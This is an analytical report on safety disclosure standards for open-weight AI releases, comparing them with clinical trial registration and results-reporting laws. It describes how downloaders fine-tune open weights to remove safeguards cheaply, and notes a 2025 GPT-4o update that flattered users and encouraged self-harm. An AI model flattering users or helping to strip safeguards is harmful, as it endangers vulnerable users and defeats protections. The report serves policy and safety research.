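# Designing enforceable safety disclosure standards for open-weight AI model releases

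## Open-weight releases and disclosure rules

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published open-weight language models. By September 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A developer may publish a safety disclosure along with a model. This is an account of the model's dangers that states what the developer tested for, how, and with what result. A disclosure rule specifies what the account must contain, who must supply it and by when.

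Medicine has far more experience with disclosure rules. For two decades, journals and governments have pressed sponsors of clinical trials to state in advance what they will measure and to report afterwards what they found. Researchers have counted how many sponsors did so.

### Weights and what people can do with them

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without asking the developer, but larger models need more powerful hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight data-centre processors, which cost upwards of $200,000 to buy, while a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal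 computer. People who cannot buy the hardware can rent it.

Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning takes much less data and computing power than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, and a university might adapt one to a minority language. Someone could also fine-tune a model to help build a weapon.

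Open-weight releases do not have to meet all the disclosure requirements of open source. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Most downloaders therefore know little about how a model was developed or tested for safety beyond what the developer chooses to tell them.

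### What changes when the weights are public

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model that ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million monthly downloads from the hosting platform Hugging Face. A platform can take down its own copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes as a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept the file can upload it elsewhere. Some developers therefore prefer a staged release, giving access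 to testers or through a hosted service before they publish the weights.

Releasing a model's weights also ends central monitoring. Every request to a closed model passes through servers where the developer can check who the customer is, look for signs of abuse and close an account. The developer receives no data from a model running on a private machine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a document by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, counts this as a risk in its own right because the developer has no way of knowing when misuse happens. Evidence of harm also arrives late and in pieces, so a promise to monitor an open-weight model after release is worth less than the same promise for a closed one.

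Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some operate outside the weights, such as a filter that screens requests and answers, and a downloader can run the model without them. Others are in the weights themselves, as when the developer has trained the model to refuse. These are vulnerable to tampering, which means changing a downloaded model, for example by further training, so that its safeguards weaken or its harmful capabilities grow. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Experiments are needed to measure how much effort tampering takes. Tse and colleagues point out that, for the largest models, hardware costs limit it mainly to well-resourced actors.

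Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, a safety test of the released version does not measure what a determined misuser could do with the model. A tampering evaluation tests what the model can do after its safeguards are removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this analysis as a requirement of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues found that most technical reports on frontier open-weight models omit it.

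### The case for openness

Open release still has safety benefits. Outsiders with the weights can check a developer's claims against the model's behavior, and they can attack the model with the tools a real attacker would use. Some research into how models work internally requires the parameters, which a paid interface does not provide. After DeepSeek released R1, independent groups did safety research on a model close to the frontier that they could otherwise have examined only through an interface.

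A more everyday benefit is privacy, because a hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending records to another company. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas a hosted model may change without notice. Models that run locally also work without an internet connection. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on their phones with no signal.

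Open weights also put pressure on prices and spread control over the technology beyond a few firms and countries. Mozilla put the best open model of September 2026 three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. There is less evidence for wider economic claims. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to economies and had to reason from open-source software. The case for gains in scrutiny and privacy is stronger, because they follow fairly directly from having the weights.

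Developers and officials often weigh these benefits against a model's marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. This measure is sensible for a single release but can mislead over a series because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, small additions accumulate. Developers are beginning to set written limits on what they will release. DeepSeek published a framework in early December that includes restrictions on opening the weights of future models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Disclosure would let outsiders verify whether developers carry out such frameworks and whether the frameworks work. Özcan and colleagues had complained a year earlier that outsiders could not verify either.

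### Auditable, enforceable, box-ticking

People outside the company can do little with the disclosure "We tested for biological risk." It would be true if one employee had typed five questions about anthrax. A hypothetical disclosure that outsiders could check might read: "On 3 March 2026 we removed the refusal training from version 1.2 of the model by the method described below and gave it the 200 multiple-choice questions of virology test T. It answered 124 correctly." Anyone who obtains the test can download version 1.2, repeat the procedure and see whether they get a score near 124 or a very different one, such as 170.

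The second statement is auditable, meaning it is precise enough for an outsider to find it false. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. The checklist covers the exact model version, the number of questions, the safeguards active during the test and the uncertainty in the score. It also covers which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer specified them in advance.

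A statement can be auditable without being reassuring or even relevant. Test T, for example, might measure textbook knowledge but miss the laboratory skill that matters, and McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard concerns the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. They also accept that some details would help an attacker. Developers should give those details to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. Release-time disclosure therefore means safety information that a developer must publish or deposit with a third party no later than the day the weights go public.

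A disclosure rule is enforceable if it specifies who must comply, sets a deadline, provides a way to detect breaches and carries a consequence that somebody in fact applies. "Developers should report biological testing" does none of these. A rule could instead require the company that publishes the weights to deposit the test, date, version and score in a registry by the day of release. The registry would compare new uploads with deposits, and hosting platforms would remove any model that lacked one. The consequence is the easiest element to fake, because a statute can set a large fine that no regulator ever levies. A rule backed only by such a fine is unenforceable.

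A disclosure rule can be precise and enforced and still allow box-ticking, where a developer meets the form of a requirement without changing the practice it was meant to change. A developer could truthfully complete every field of the better statement using the easiest test it could find, run after management had fixed the release date, so that no decision depended on the result. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) recounts a cruder case in medicine, a 2005 complaint that certain drug companies left fields in trial registries empty or filled them with meaningless entries. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* records that journal editors responded by refusing to accept registrations with missing fields or "uninformative terminology". An easy test in a completed field is much harder to detect than an empty field.

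### Four institutions from medicine

A trial registry is a public database where researchers enter a clinical trial's plan before it starts and its results after it ends. The largest American one, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024. An entry names the treatment, what the trial compares it with, the number of patients sought, the funder, and the outcomes the trial will measure. Depositing a dated plan before anyone knows the results is called pre-registration. It lets readers see which trials never reported results, and it exposes outcome switching, where researchers report different outcomes from those they registered without saying so. Early evidence for registries came in 1986, when the researcher John Simes combined trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer twice, once using published trials and once using registered ones, and got different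 results.

A reporting checklist applies at the end of a study and sets out what the research report must contain. The best known, CONSORT, covers randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. A similar checklist, ARRIVE, covers animal studies. CONSORT dates from 1996, and its current version has 30 items, including how the researchers chose the number of patients, who knew which treatment each patient got, and every harm in each group. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, stress that the checklist does not test a trial's quality, because a bad trial can satisfy it if the report describes the trial fully.

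Clinical trial registries filled up after journals made registration a condition of publication. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, then a group of eleven journals, announced that its members would consider a trial only if its sponsor had registered it before the first patient enrolled. Trials already under way had until the following year to register. The editors had no legal power, but they were gatekeepers, parties whose acceptance the duty-holder needs. Funders are gatekeepers for universities, and model-hosting platforms may be for AI developers. Hopewell and colleagues note, however, that only 78 of 168 high-impact medical journals surveyed in 2014 stated registration as a requirement of submission.

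A reporting law allows the state to enforce a duty to disclose. The main US law on reporting clinical trial results, passed in 2007, places that duty on a "responsible party", usually the sponsor, who must generally post results within a year of the trial's primary completion date (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025, *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends notices to parties it believes have broken the law. Researchers judge such laws by the compliance rate, the share of those under a duty to report who did so. The rate means little unless readers know whether it includes late reports.

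### How far the comparison holds

Medicine needs disclosure rules for the same reasons AI does. Private companies pay for much of the testing of their own products, and a review of 75 methodological studies, cited by Hopewell and colleagues, found that industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other research. Companies have also had reason to report selectively. Between 1994 and 1998, the maker of the antidepressant Paxil tested it on adolescents in a trial known as Study 329. In a 1998 internal memo, the company judged it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trial had not shown the drug to work. The 2001 article on the trial described the drug as effective and well tolerated, and gave the data on suicide risk in a table. New York's attorney general sued the company for fraud in 2004. According to Fernández-González, the scandal did much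 to bring the World Health Organization into trial registration.

The same reporting failures occur in AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives examples such as a team that runs three studies and publishes only the favourable one, and a report that omits the model's name and version. McCaslin and colleagues describe developers who report only tests made with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it may be once someone bypasses them. AI lacks medicine's long record of measuring these failures.

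The comparison with drug trials is loose in other ways. A large trial takes years, so a registry can record the plan long before there are results. A developer can test a model in an afternoon, look at the score and then write the "plan". Large trials are also expensive, with a median cost of $21.4 million for late-stage company trials by one estimate, whereas a developer can run twenty versions of a test for little money and report only one. However, an outsider with the weights can sometimes repeat the test, which a reader of a drug trial can't do.

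Drug sponsors also need a licence to sell. American law has required some form of approval since the 1930s, and according to *Certified Safe* (2024), amendments in 1962 gave the FDA 180 days to refuse a drug and required trials of whether it works. Public reporting in medicine therefore supplements a confidential file that a regulator has already seen. AI developers need no general licence of that kind to release a model, and the public disclosure may be all that anyone outside the company ever sees. Getting that disclosure right therefore matters more than it does in medicine, although there is less authority behind it.

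Released weights can't be withdrawn the way a drug can, and this difference matters most for the design of a disclosure rule. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and many patients suffered, but the drug did leave the market. A trial result posted a year late can still change what doctors prescribe. A tampering evaluation posted a year after the weights can warn companies that build on the model and help defenders prepare, but it can't inform the decision to release. The one-year deadline in American trial law would therefore be nearly useless for open-weight releases.

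Which of medicine's disclosure rules changed what sponsors did as well as what they wrote, and which of those would still work on a developer whose only real deadline is the day it uploads the weights?

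## What open-weight developers publish about safety

Developers usually publish two documents with an open-weight model. The technical report is a long paper on how the developer built and tested the model. The model card is a shorter page on the hosting platform covering the model's intended use, performance and limitations. Apart from some recent legal duties, developers decide how much to write about safety in either document.

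Several research groups have counted what these documents contain. Most of the items they counted were voluntary, so the results measure developers' habits rather than their compliance with rules, even though they look like the compliance rates reported for clinical trials.

### Safeguards reported for popular models

To choose language models, Casper and colleagues ranked organisations on Hugging Face by total downloads as of 15 October 2025, took the top ten that had released a general-purpose model that year, and picked each one's most downloaded model. Taking one model per organisation stops a prolific developer from filling the list. Where a developer documents several sizes together, as Alibaba does with Qwen3, they counted the family as one model. The resulting list has no model from Meta or Mistral and contains ten entries: Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's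 Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE-Deep, Z.AI's GLM-4.5 and a research model called LLaDA-8B.

The image and video models were chosen because earlier studies had identified them as common tools for making deepfakes. The results table lists six, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Tencent's HunyuanVideo, although the count in the accompanying text is five.

For each model, the researchers looked in the technical report and model card for five kinds of safeguard. They counted tampering evaluations and staged deployment (another name for staged release), as well as three others:

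- Training data curation removes hazardous material so that the model never learns it.
- Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards hard to strip out by later fine-tuning.
- Provenance methods, such as a watermark hidden in the weights, help people identify a model or its modified descendants later.

They then graded the length of the discussion as no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper. The table below counts the models whose documents had any mention.

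| Safeguard | Language model families (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | 6 | 2 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering evaluations | 1 | 0 |
| Staged deployment | 0 | 0 |
| Provenance | 0 | 0 |

There were nine mentions out of a possible 80. DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5 had none. OpenAI ran the only tampering evaluation, on gpt-oss, and published it in a separate paper.

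Six developers mentioned data curation, but only IBM gave it a section. Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph, but some of this text is about later safety training rather than filtering the original data. The difference matters for open weights because a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo late safety training, whereas a downloader who wants knowledge the model never had must supply it.

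Incomplete reporting also hinders research. Some experiments have found that filtering training data greatly reduces what a model knows about biological threats, but the filtering applied to gpt-oss seemed ineffective. Casper and colleagues found it hard to explain the difference because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power it used to do so.

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They offer three possible explanations for the gaps: developers are not using the techniques, they are using them without writing about it, or the techniques are not yet good enough to use. I expect the mix of reasons to differ by safeguard.

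A developer that reports no tamper-resistance methods may have had nothing worth reporting, because even the best ones fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning when independent teams attack them. The same may be true of watermarks, which ordinary modifications can make undetectable. If a developer reports no tampering evaluation, it more likely skipped the test or kept the result to itself. A basic fine-tuning attack can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, researchers have published two toolkits for running such tests, and a company that can afford to train a popular model can afford at least a rough version.

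The grading also leaves out developers' work on companion models that screen requests and answers for harmful content. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have each released such models, and Mistral released one called Shieldstral in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Casper and colleagues excluded these tools because anyone running the weights can switch them off. Excluding them is reasonable for judging misuse by a determined attacker, but a hospital that wants to deploy a model responsibly may care more about the companion model than about anything in the table.

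### Evaluations designed for open weights

A later, larger review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, covered 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. In the paper, published by the research organisation RAND, they argue that developers mostly evaluate open-weight models with methods designed for closed ones, which miss the risks that come with public weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches and check each family against four of them, PE1 to PE4. One family fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none.

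This result covers 37 families and another six months of releases, which makes it less likely that Casper and colleagues happened to choose an unrepresentative ten. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

The one-in-37 figure measures developers against what four researchers think good practice should be, so it is not a compliance rate. Paskov and colleagues published their criteria in May 2026, after all the models they reviewed had been released, so no developer could have been trying to meet them. By contrast, a drug company that misses the reporting deadline in American law has broken a rule it knew about. The figure is still useful as a baseline for a future rule, and it suggests that such a rule would require something new from nearly every developer.

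It is less clear exactly what a rule should require. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under tampering. A developer could therefore run one weak attack, report that the model stayed safe, and truthfully claim to have done a tampering evaluation. Any rule would have to require developers to report how hard they tried to make the model unsafe.

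The lack of a shared standard already makes it hard to compare the safety of models released around the same time. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss but presented no comparable evaluations. Both companies may have privately judged their models safe, but outsiders could not verify that judgement.

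### Transparency scores for whole companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of openness among AI companies, covers more than safety. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each based on whether the company has disclosed a particular thing about its main model, from the sources of the training data to how people use the finished product. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025.

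Some of that fall may be because the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. But scores fell for all six companies whose changes they list. Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, and Mistral lost 37. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta had published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4.

Open developers scored higher than closed ones on average, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Those two averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. These figures imply averages of roughly 50 for the five open developers and 35 for the eight closed ones. OpenAI counts as closed here because the researchers scored its o3 model and not gpt-oss.

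Part of the gap comes from how much effort companies put into reporting. IBM and AI21 Labs wrote their own transparency reports for the index, while the researchers had to compile DeepSeek's and Alibaba's from public material. Wan and colleagues say that companies that prepare their own reports and engage with the scoring tend to score considerably higher, but Meta wrote its own report and still scored poorly.

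IBM's result shows why a general transparency score is a poor substitute for a safety disclosure. A company can be unusually open about its data, computing power and policies and still leave out tampering evaluations, the tests that matter most once the weights are public. IBM got 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* identifies Granite 3.3 as the model behind that score. Casper and colleagues also reviewed Granite 3.3's documents and found a full section on data curation but no mention of tampering evaluations or any of the other three safeguards.

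The index is more informative about the quality of the evaluations that companies publish. Most companies report many tests of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. Only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out the answers or had already seen them. Many of these disclosures are not auditable in the sense used earlier.

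Any disclosure rule has to address model updates. Another index, Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, gives credit for an updated model only if the developer's disclosures are explicitly about the new release, though the developer may state that certain components have not changed. The index concerns access to weights, data and methods, but the same approach applied to safety would stop a company from citing last year's safety tests for this year's model.

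### Model cards across Hugging Face

The reviews so far concern a few dozen prominent developers, but Hugging Face hosts nearly three million public models, many of them modified versions of other developers' models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The researchers used a program to gather the available information about each model into a standard, machine-readable record. About 17% of the records had anything in the limitations field, and about 10% had a safety-risk assessment.

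These percentages probably understate what developers have written. The program can miss a safety discussion in a linked paper or under an unusual heading, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that information about a model is often scattered. Still, a platform or regulator checking a hundred thousand models would have to use similar software, so information the program can't find is of limited use for enforcement.

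*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a much smaller study, got a much higher figure. It found a safety evaluation section in about 65% of 100 Hugging Face model cards, though many of these sections were superficial. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing requirements. The two studies' samples and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

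*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of empty sections by comparing two snapshots of Hugging Face. In the first, which covers model cards up to 2022, 4,546 cards had a section related to risk, and 367 of those sections (8%) contained no risk information. In the second, which covers cards up to 2024, 64,116 cards had one, and 54,448 of those sections (85%) contained nothing substantive. The number of risk sections grew fourteenfold in two years, while the number with real content only a little more than doubled. Removing duplicates left 2,672 cards with unique risk content.

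Many of these risk sections are box-ticking, even though developers faced no legal penalty for leaving them out. A likely cause is that developers copied other cards or left templates unfilled. A rule that only required a risk section would have counted all 64,116 cards as compliant.

The model cards that discuss risk mostly cover biased outputs and models that perform poorly or break under unfamiliar conditions. Those are real problems for users, but neither category includes the kind of risk that matters here, such as a highly capable open-weight model helping someone attack a power grid.

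*Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that graded model documentation from 0 to 5 and found higher scores among the 1,000 most downloaded models than among the 1,000 least downloaded. A rule aimed at major developers would therefore start with those who already document the most. It would miss many modified copies, including those whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate "Safety Card" for each model to address this. Developers fill in a checklist on whether they repeated the safety evaluation after further training, whether the model became less safe than the one it came from, and how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. These questions are useful for a modified model, whose maker may otherwise just repeat the original developer's claims.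 However, quantitative evidence is optional. Without giving a refusal rate, a developer can tick a box stating that the model refuses a type of harmful request, a claim that an outsider would struggle to disprove.

### How Z.AI changed its practice

Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, was one of four language model developers with no mention of any safeguard in Casper and colleagues' table, which covered its 2025 release, GLM-4.5. By August 2026, Z.AI was taking a quite different approach with GLM-5.3.

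Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI, citing the risk that people could use GLM-5.3 for harm as well as good, first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. The company then broadened access, including through a hosted interface, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. If the earlier table had included GLM-5.3, a sentence describing this process in the release documents would have been the only entry under staged deployment.

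In November 2026 Z.AI and Concordia AI published their risk management framework. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.AI. The framework sorts models into three zones. A green-zone model can have a full open-weight release if its risk remains broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or staged release, and the developer suspends or postpones the release of a red-zone model.

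The framework treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release, and calls for retesting after a material change to the training data, training methods, architecture or tools. It recommends publishing detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights. For models that reason at length before answering, the model card should state whether safety monitoring covers the whole chain of reasoning or just the final output, and what risk remains.

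This goes well beyond anything in the GLM-4.5 documents, and it comes partly from a company that will bear the consequences. There are two reasons for caution. First, the account of the GLM-5.3 release rests on Z.AI's own statement and gives no test results, so outsiders learn the order of events but not what the security partners found. Second, under the framework, models well below the best closed ones need only "lighter-touch measures", and the framework gives no figure for where "well below" begins. Because open models are only a few months behind, that boundary could determine whether a developer runs a serious evaluation or a simplified one.

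Z.AI made these changes voluntarily and could reverse them. Another developer, AI21 Labs, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 transparency index but not for the 2025 one.

### Unreported work and untested claims

The 2024 transparency index provides some evidence of how much information developers have but don't publish. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports instead of relying on what was already public, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. This new information earned AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha about half of their points. Companies had evidently left much of it unpublished simply because nobody had asked for it in a standard form.

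The new information mostly concerned data workers, computing power and usage policies, which are less awkward to reveal than a model's ability to help with a weapon, so it does not show that developers are withholding tampering evaluations. Some of it only confirmed that companies had not done something. Several clarified, for example, that they had used no human labour to create training data. Such statements are still far more useful to readers than a blank.

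Counting what developers mention doesn't show whether their statements are true. Casper and colleagues would give a false paragraph about data filtering the same grade as a true one. Readers of most release documents have no second opinion on the claims, but the gpt-oss evaluation had a partial check because OpenAI consulted outsiders on its method. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine. After reading the published paper, METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partially addressed all six recommendations that METR considered most urgent.

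Open-weight developers have no equivalent of a clinical trial registry to show which tests they planned to run. A developer that tests a model for biological risk and gets an unfavorable result can leave the test out of the technical report, and readers can't tell from the report that it was run.

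## How many trial sponsors report results as the law requires

Several teams have downloaded American and European trial registries and counted how often sponsors posted results as the law requires. Across these counts, 13% to 50% of trials had results on time, and roughly 40% to 80% had results at all. The figures vary partly because sponsors behaved differently and partly because the teams counted different things.

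### What American law requires

The wording of the 2007 US law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), left sponsors and researchers disagreeing about which trials it covered. The US health department clarified this in late 2016 with a regulation known as the Final Rule.

The rule applies to "applicable clinical trials". These are studies in which researchers assign people a drug, biological product or medical device that the FDA regulates, and which have some link to the United States. The rule leaves out observational studies, most trials of behavioural treatments, feasibility studies of devices, and phase 1 trials, which are usually small first tests of a drug's safety.

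A sponsor can pass its role as responsible party to the principal investigator, the researcher who leads the trial. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025), the responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The journal editors are stricter and require registration before anyone enrols. Results are due within one year of the primary completion date, the day of the last participant's final visit for the trial's main outcome.

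Califf and colleagues describe the permitted delays. A sponsor can delay reporting results for up to two years by certifying, before the deadline, that it wants approval for a new product or for a new use of an existing one. It can also request an extension for good cause, or a waiver. A sponsor that misses the deadline without a certification, extension or waiver risks a fine of more than $10,000 a day.

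Sponsors are also legally responsible for the accuracy of their registry entries. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) explain in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* that a sponsor has still broken the law if a trial looks overdue only because the sponsor entered a wrong date. Outsiders can therefore judge a sponsor by its registry entries without investigating each trial.

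### What European law requires

European rules cover nearly all drug trials beyond phase 1. In a 2012 guideline, the European Commission told sponsors to post results on the EU Clinical Trials Register within 12 months of a trial's end, including for trials dating back to 2004. The software for posting results arrived late, so sponsors had until 21 December 2016 to catch up.

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since 2022, introduced a new registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). Article 37 requires sponsors to post a scientific summary of the results and one for laypeople. Both are due within 12 months of the trial's end, or six months for trials in children, unless the sponsor obtained an extension in advance. The scientific summary should describe the participants, the outcomes and any adverse effects.

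According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), national regulators authorise and supervise the trials in their own countries, and the EMA maintains the registry.

The European reporting period often starts later than the American one, because many trials keep following patients after measuring the main outcome. On-time rates from the two systems therefore do not measure quite the same delay.

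### Early counts in America and Europe

Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and that the American reporting law likely covered. Sponsors posted results within 12 months of completion for 13.4% of these trials, and by late September 2013 for 38.3%. Sponsors of the most recent trials had only about 13 months to report, which lowers the second figure.

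A larger problem was that many of these trials were not legally required to report results. From a sample, the team estimated that 45% of industry-funded trials were exempt, compared with 6% of those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 9% of those with other government or academic funding. The on-time rate for industry trials was 17%, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines* (2015). If the sample was typical and none of the exempt trials had reported, companies met the deadline for about 31% of the trials they were required to report. The published rate was probably too low, but even with this generous correction, companies missed the deadline for most of those trials.

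Compliance was easier to measure on the European register because the reporting duty had few exceptions. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, downloaded all 31,821 trial records in January 2018 and found 7,274 whose results were clearly due. Sponsors had posted results for 3,601 of these, or 49.5%. This figure includes late reports, so it is comparable to the American figure of 38.3%, not 13.4%.

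A further 3,392 trials had finished in every country but had no completion date in the register, although sponsors should have entered one. Goldacre and colleagues left these trials out because they could not tell whether the results were due. Of the 3,270 that otherwise qualified for the study, only 22% had results. Results were already due for about 90% of comparable trials with dates. If the same share of the undated trials were due, the overall reporting rate would fall from 49.5% to about 42%.

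Some results missing from the registry are published elsewhere. Goldacre and colleagues searched for results from a random sample of 100 of the unreported trials and found 46 in journals and five in other publications. The sponsors of those 51 trials had still broken the rule. The registry's standard form also covers every planned outcome and all adverse events, while journal articles vary widely in what they include.

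### Counts under the Final Rule

The Final Rule defined a covered trial using specific fields in the registry, so a program could apply the definition to every entry. DeVito and colleagues did this for all 316,342 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov on 16 September 2019. They removed 294,817 that fell outside the rule, 16,650 that were not yet due and 666 with a certified delay. They also left out trials whose entries were too incomplete or inconsistent to show whether results were due, so the count favours sponsors.

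That left 4,209 trials. Sponsors had submitted results for 2,686 of them (63.8%), including 1,722 (40.9% of the total) on time. They had submitted none for the other 1,523. The team counted results from the day of submission, even if registry staff were still reviewing them, so slow reviews do not explain the delays.

The median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit, so many late sponsors missed the deadline by weeks or months rather than years. Because a late disclosure cannot inform the decision to release a model's weights, the on-time rate of 40.9% is a better guide than the overall rate of 63.8% to what a release-day deadline might achieve.

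The on-time rate was flat from July 2018 to the end of the study, but the rule was still new then, and the reporting rate has risen since. DeVito and colleagues set up a public tracker (now the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*), which by April 2025 showed that 20,039 of 25,691 covered trials, or 78%, had reported results. Malički and colleagues describe these as reported within a year, but the tracker has a separate label for late reports and a headline figure for all reported trials, so the 78% probably includes late ones.

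In 2026, the FDA published an internal analysis in which 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the duty had no results on the registry, so about 70% did. This is lower than the tracker's 78%, but it doesn't necessarily mean that reporting got worse, because the FDA selected its trials differently and can consult confidential files. Neither figure measures the share of trials that currently report on time.

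### One European cohort, several compliance rates

The first study of CTIS appeared in April 2026 as a preprint, *Assessing Compliance with Reporting Requirements in European Phase II–IV Clinical Trials*. Its lead author, Till Bruckner, runs the campaign group TranspariMED and summarizes the study in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* (2026). His team used data from November 2025 to examine the first 234 trials whose results were due under the new law. Sponsors had reported results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and had not fully reported them for the other 98.

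Health Action International (2026) broke down those 98 in a letter it sent to the EMA with 19 other groups. Forty-seven had no scientific results document. Four had full scientific results but no layperson summary. The other 47 had a document that omitted the number of participants, the data for at least one main outcome, or both.

Some of these documents stated that nobody had analysed the results or that analysis was still under way. Others described outcomes in vague prose or contained redacted data on treatment groups or key outcomes. In a few cases, the researchers could not tell whether the trial had enrolled anyone.

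The same 234 trials produce very different compliance rates, depending on how much a sponsor must do to count as compliant.

| What counts as compliance | Trials | Share of 234 |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific results document with any content, at any time | 187 | 80% |
| A document with participant numbers and all main outcomes, at any time | 140 | 60% |
| The same, plus a layperson summary | 136 | 58% |
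| The same two documents, on time | 116 | 50% |
| The same two documents, on time, with everything the law requires in them | Unknown | At most 50% |

The value in the last row is unknown because, according to Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight*, the researchers checked the scientific summaries for only two of the 24 items the law requires. Citeline sells compliance services to drug companies, so it has an interest in worrying them, but it also reports that the researchers acknowledge in the preprint that their rate is probably too high.

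The 47 inadequate documents account for the difference between 80% and 60%. They do little more than show that something was uploaded, but a count of uploads would include all of them. The EMA plans to publish the number of trials with available results summaries by the end of 2026. Unless someone reads the documents first, that number could resemble the top row of the table.

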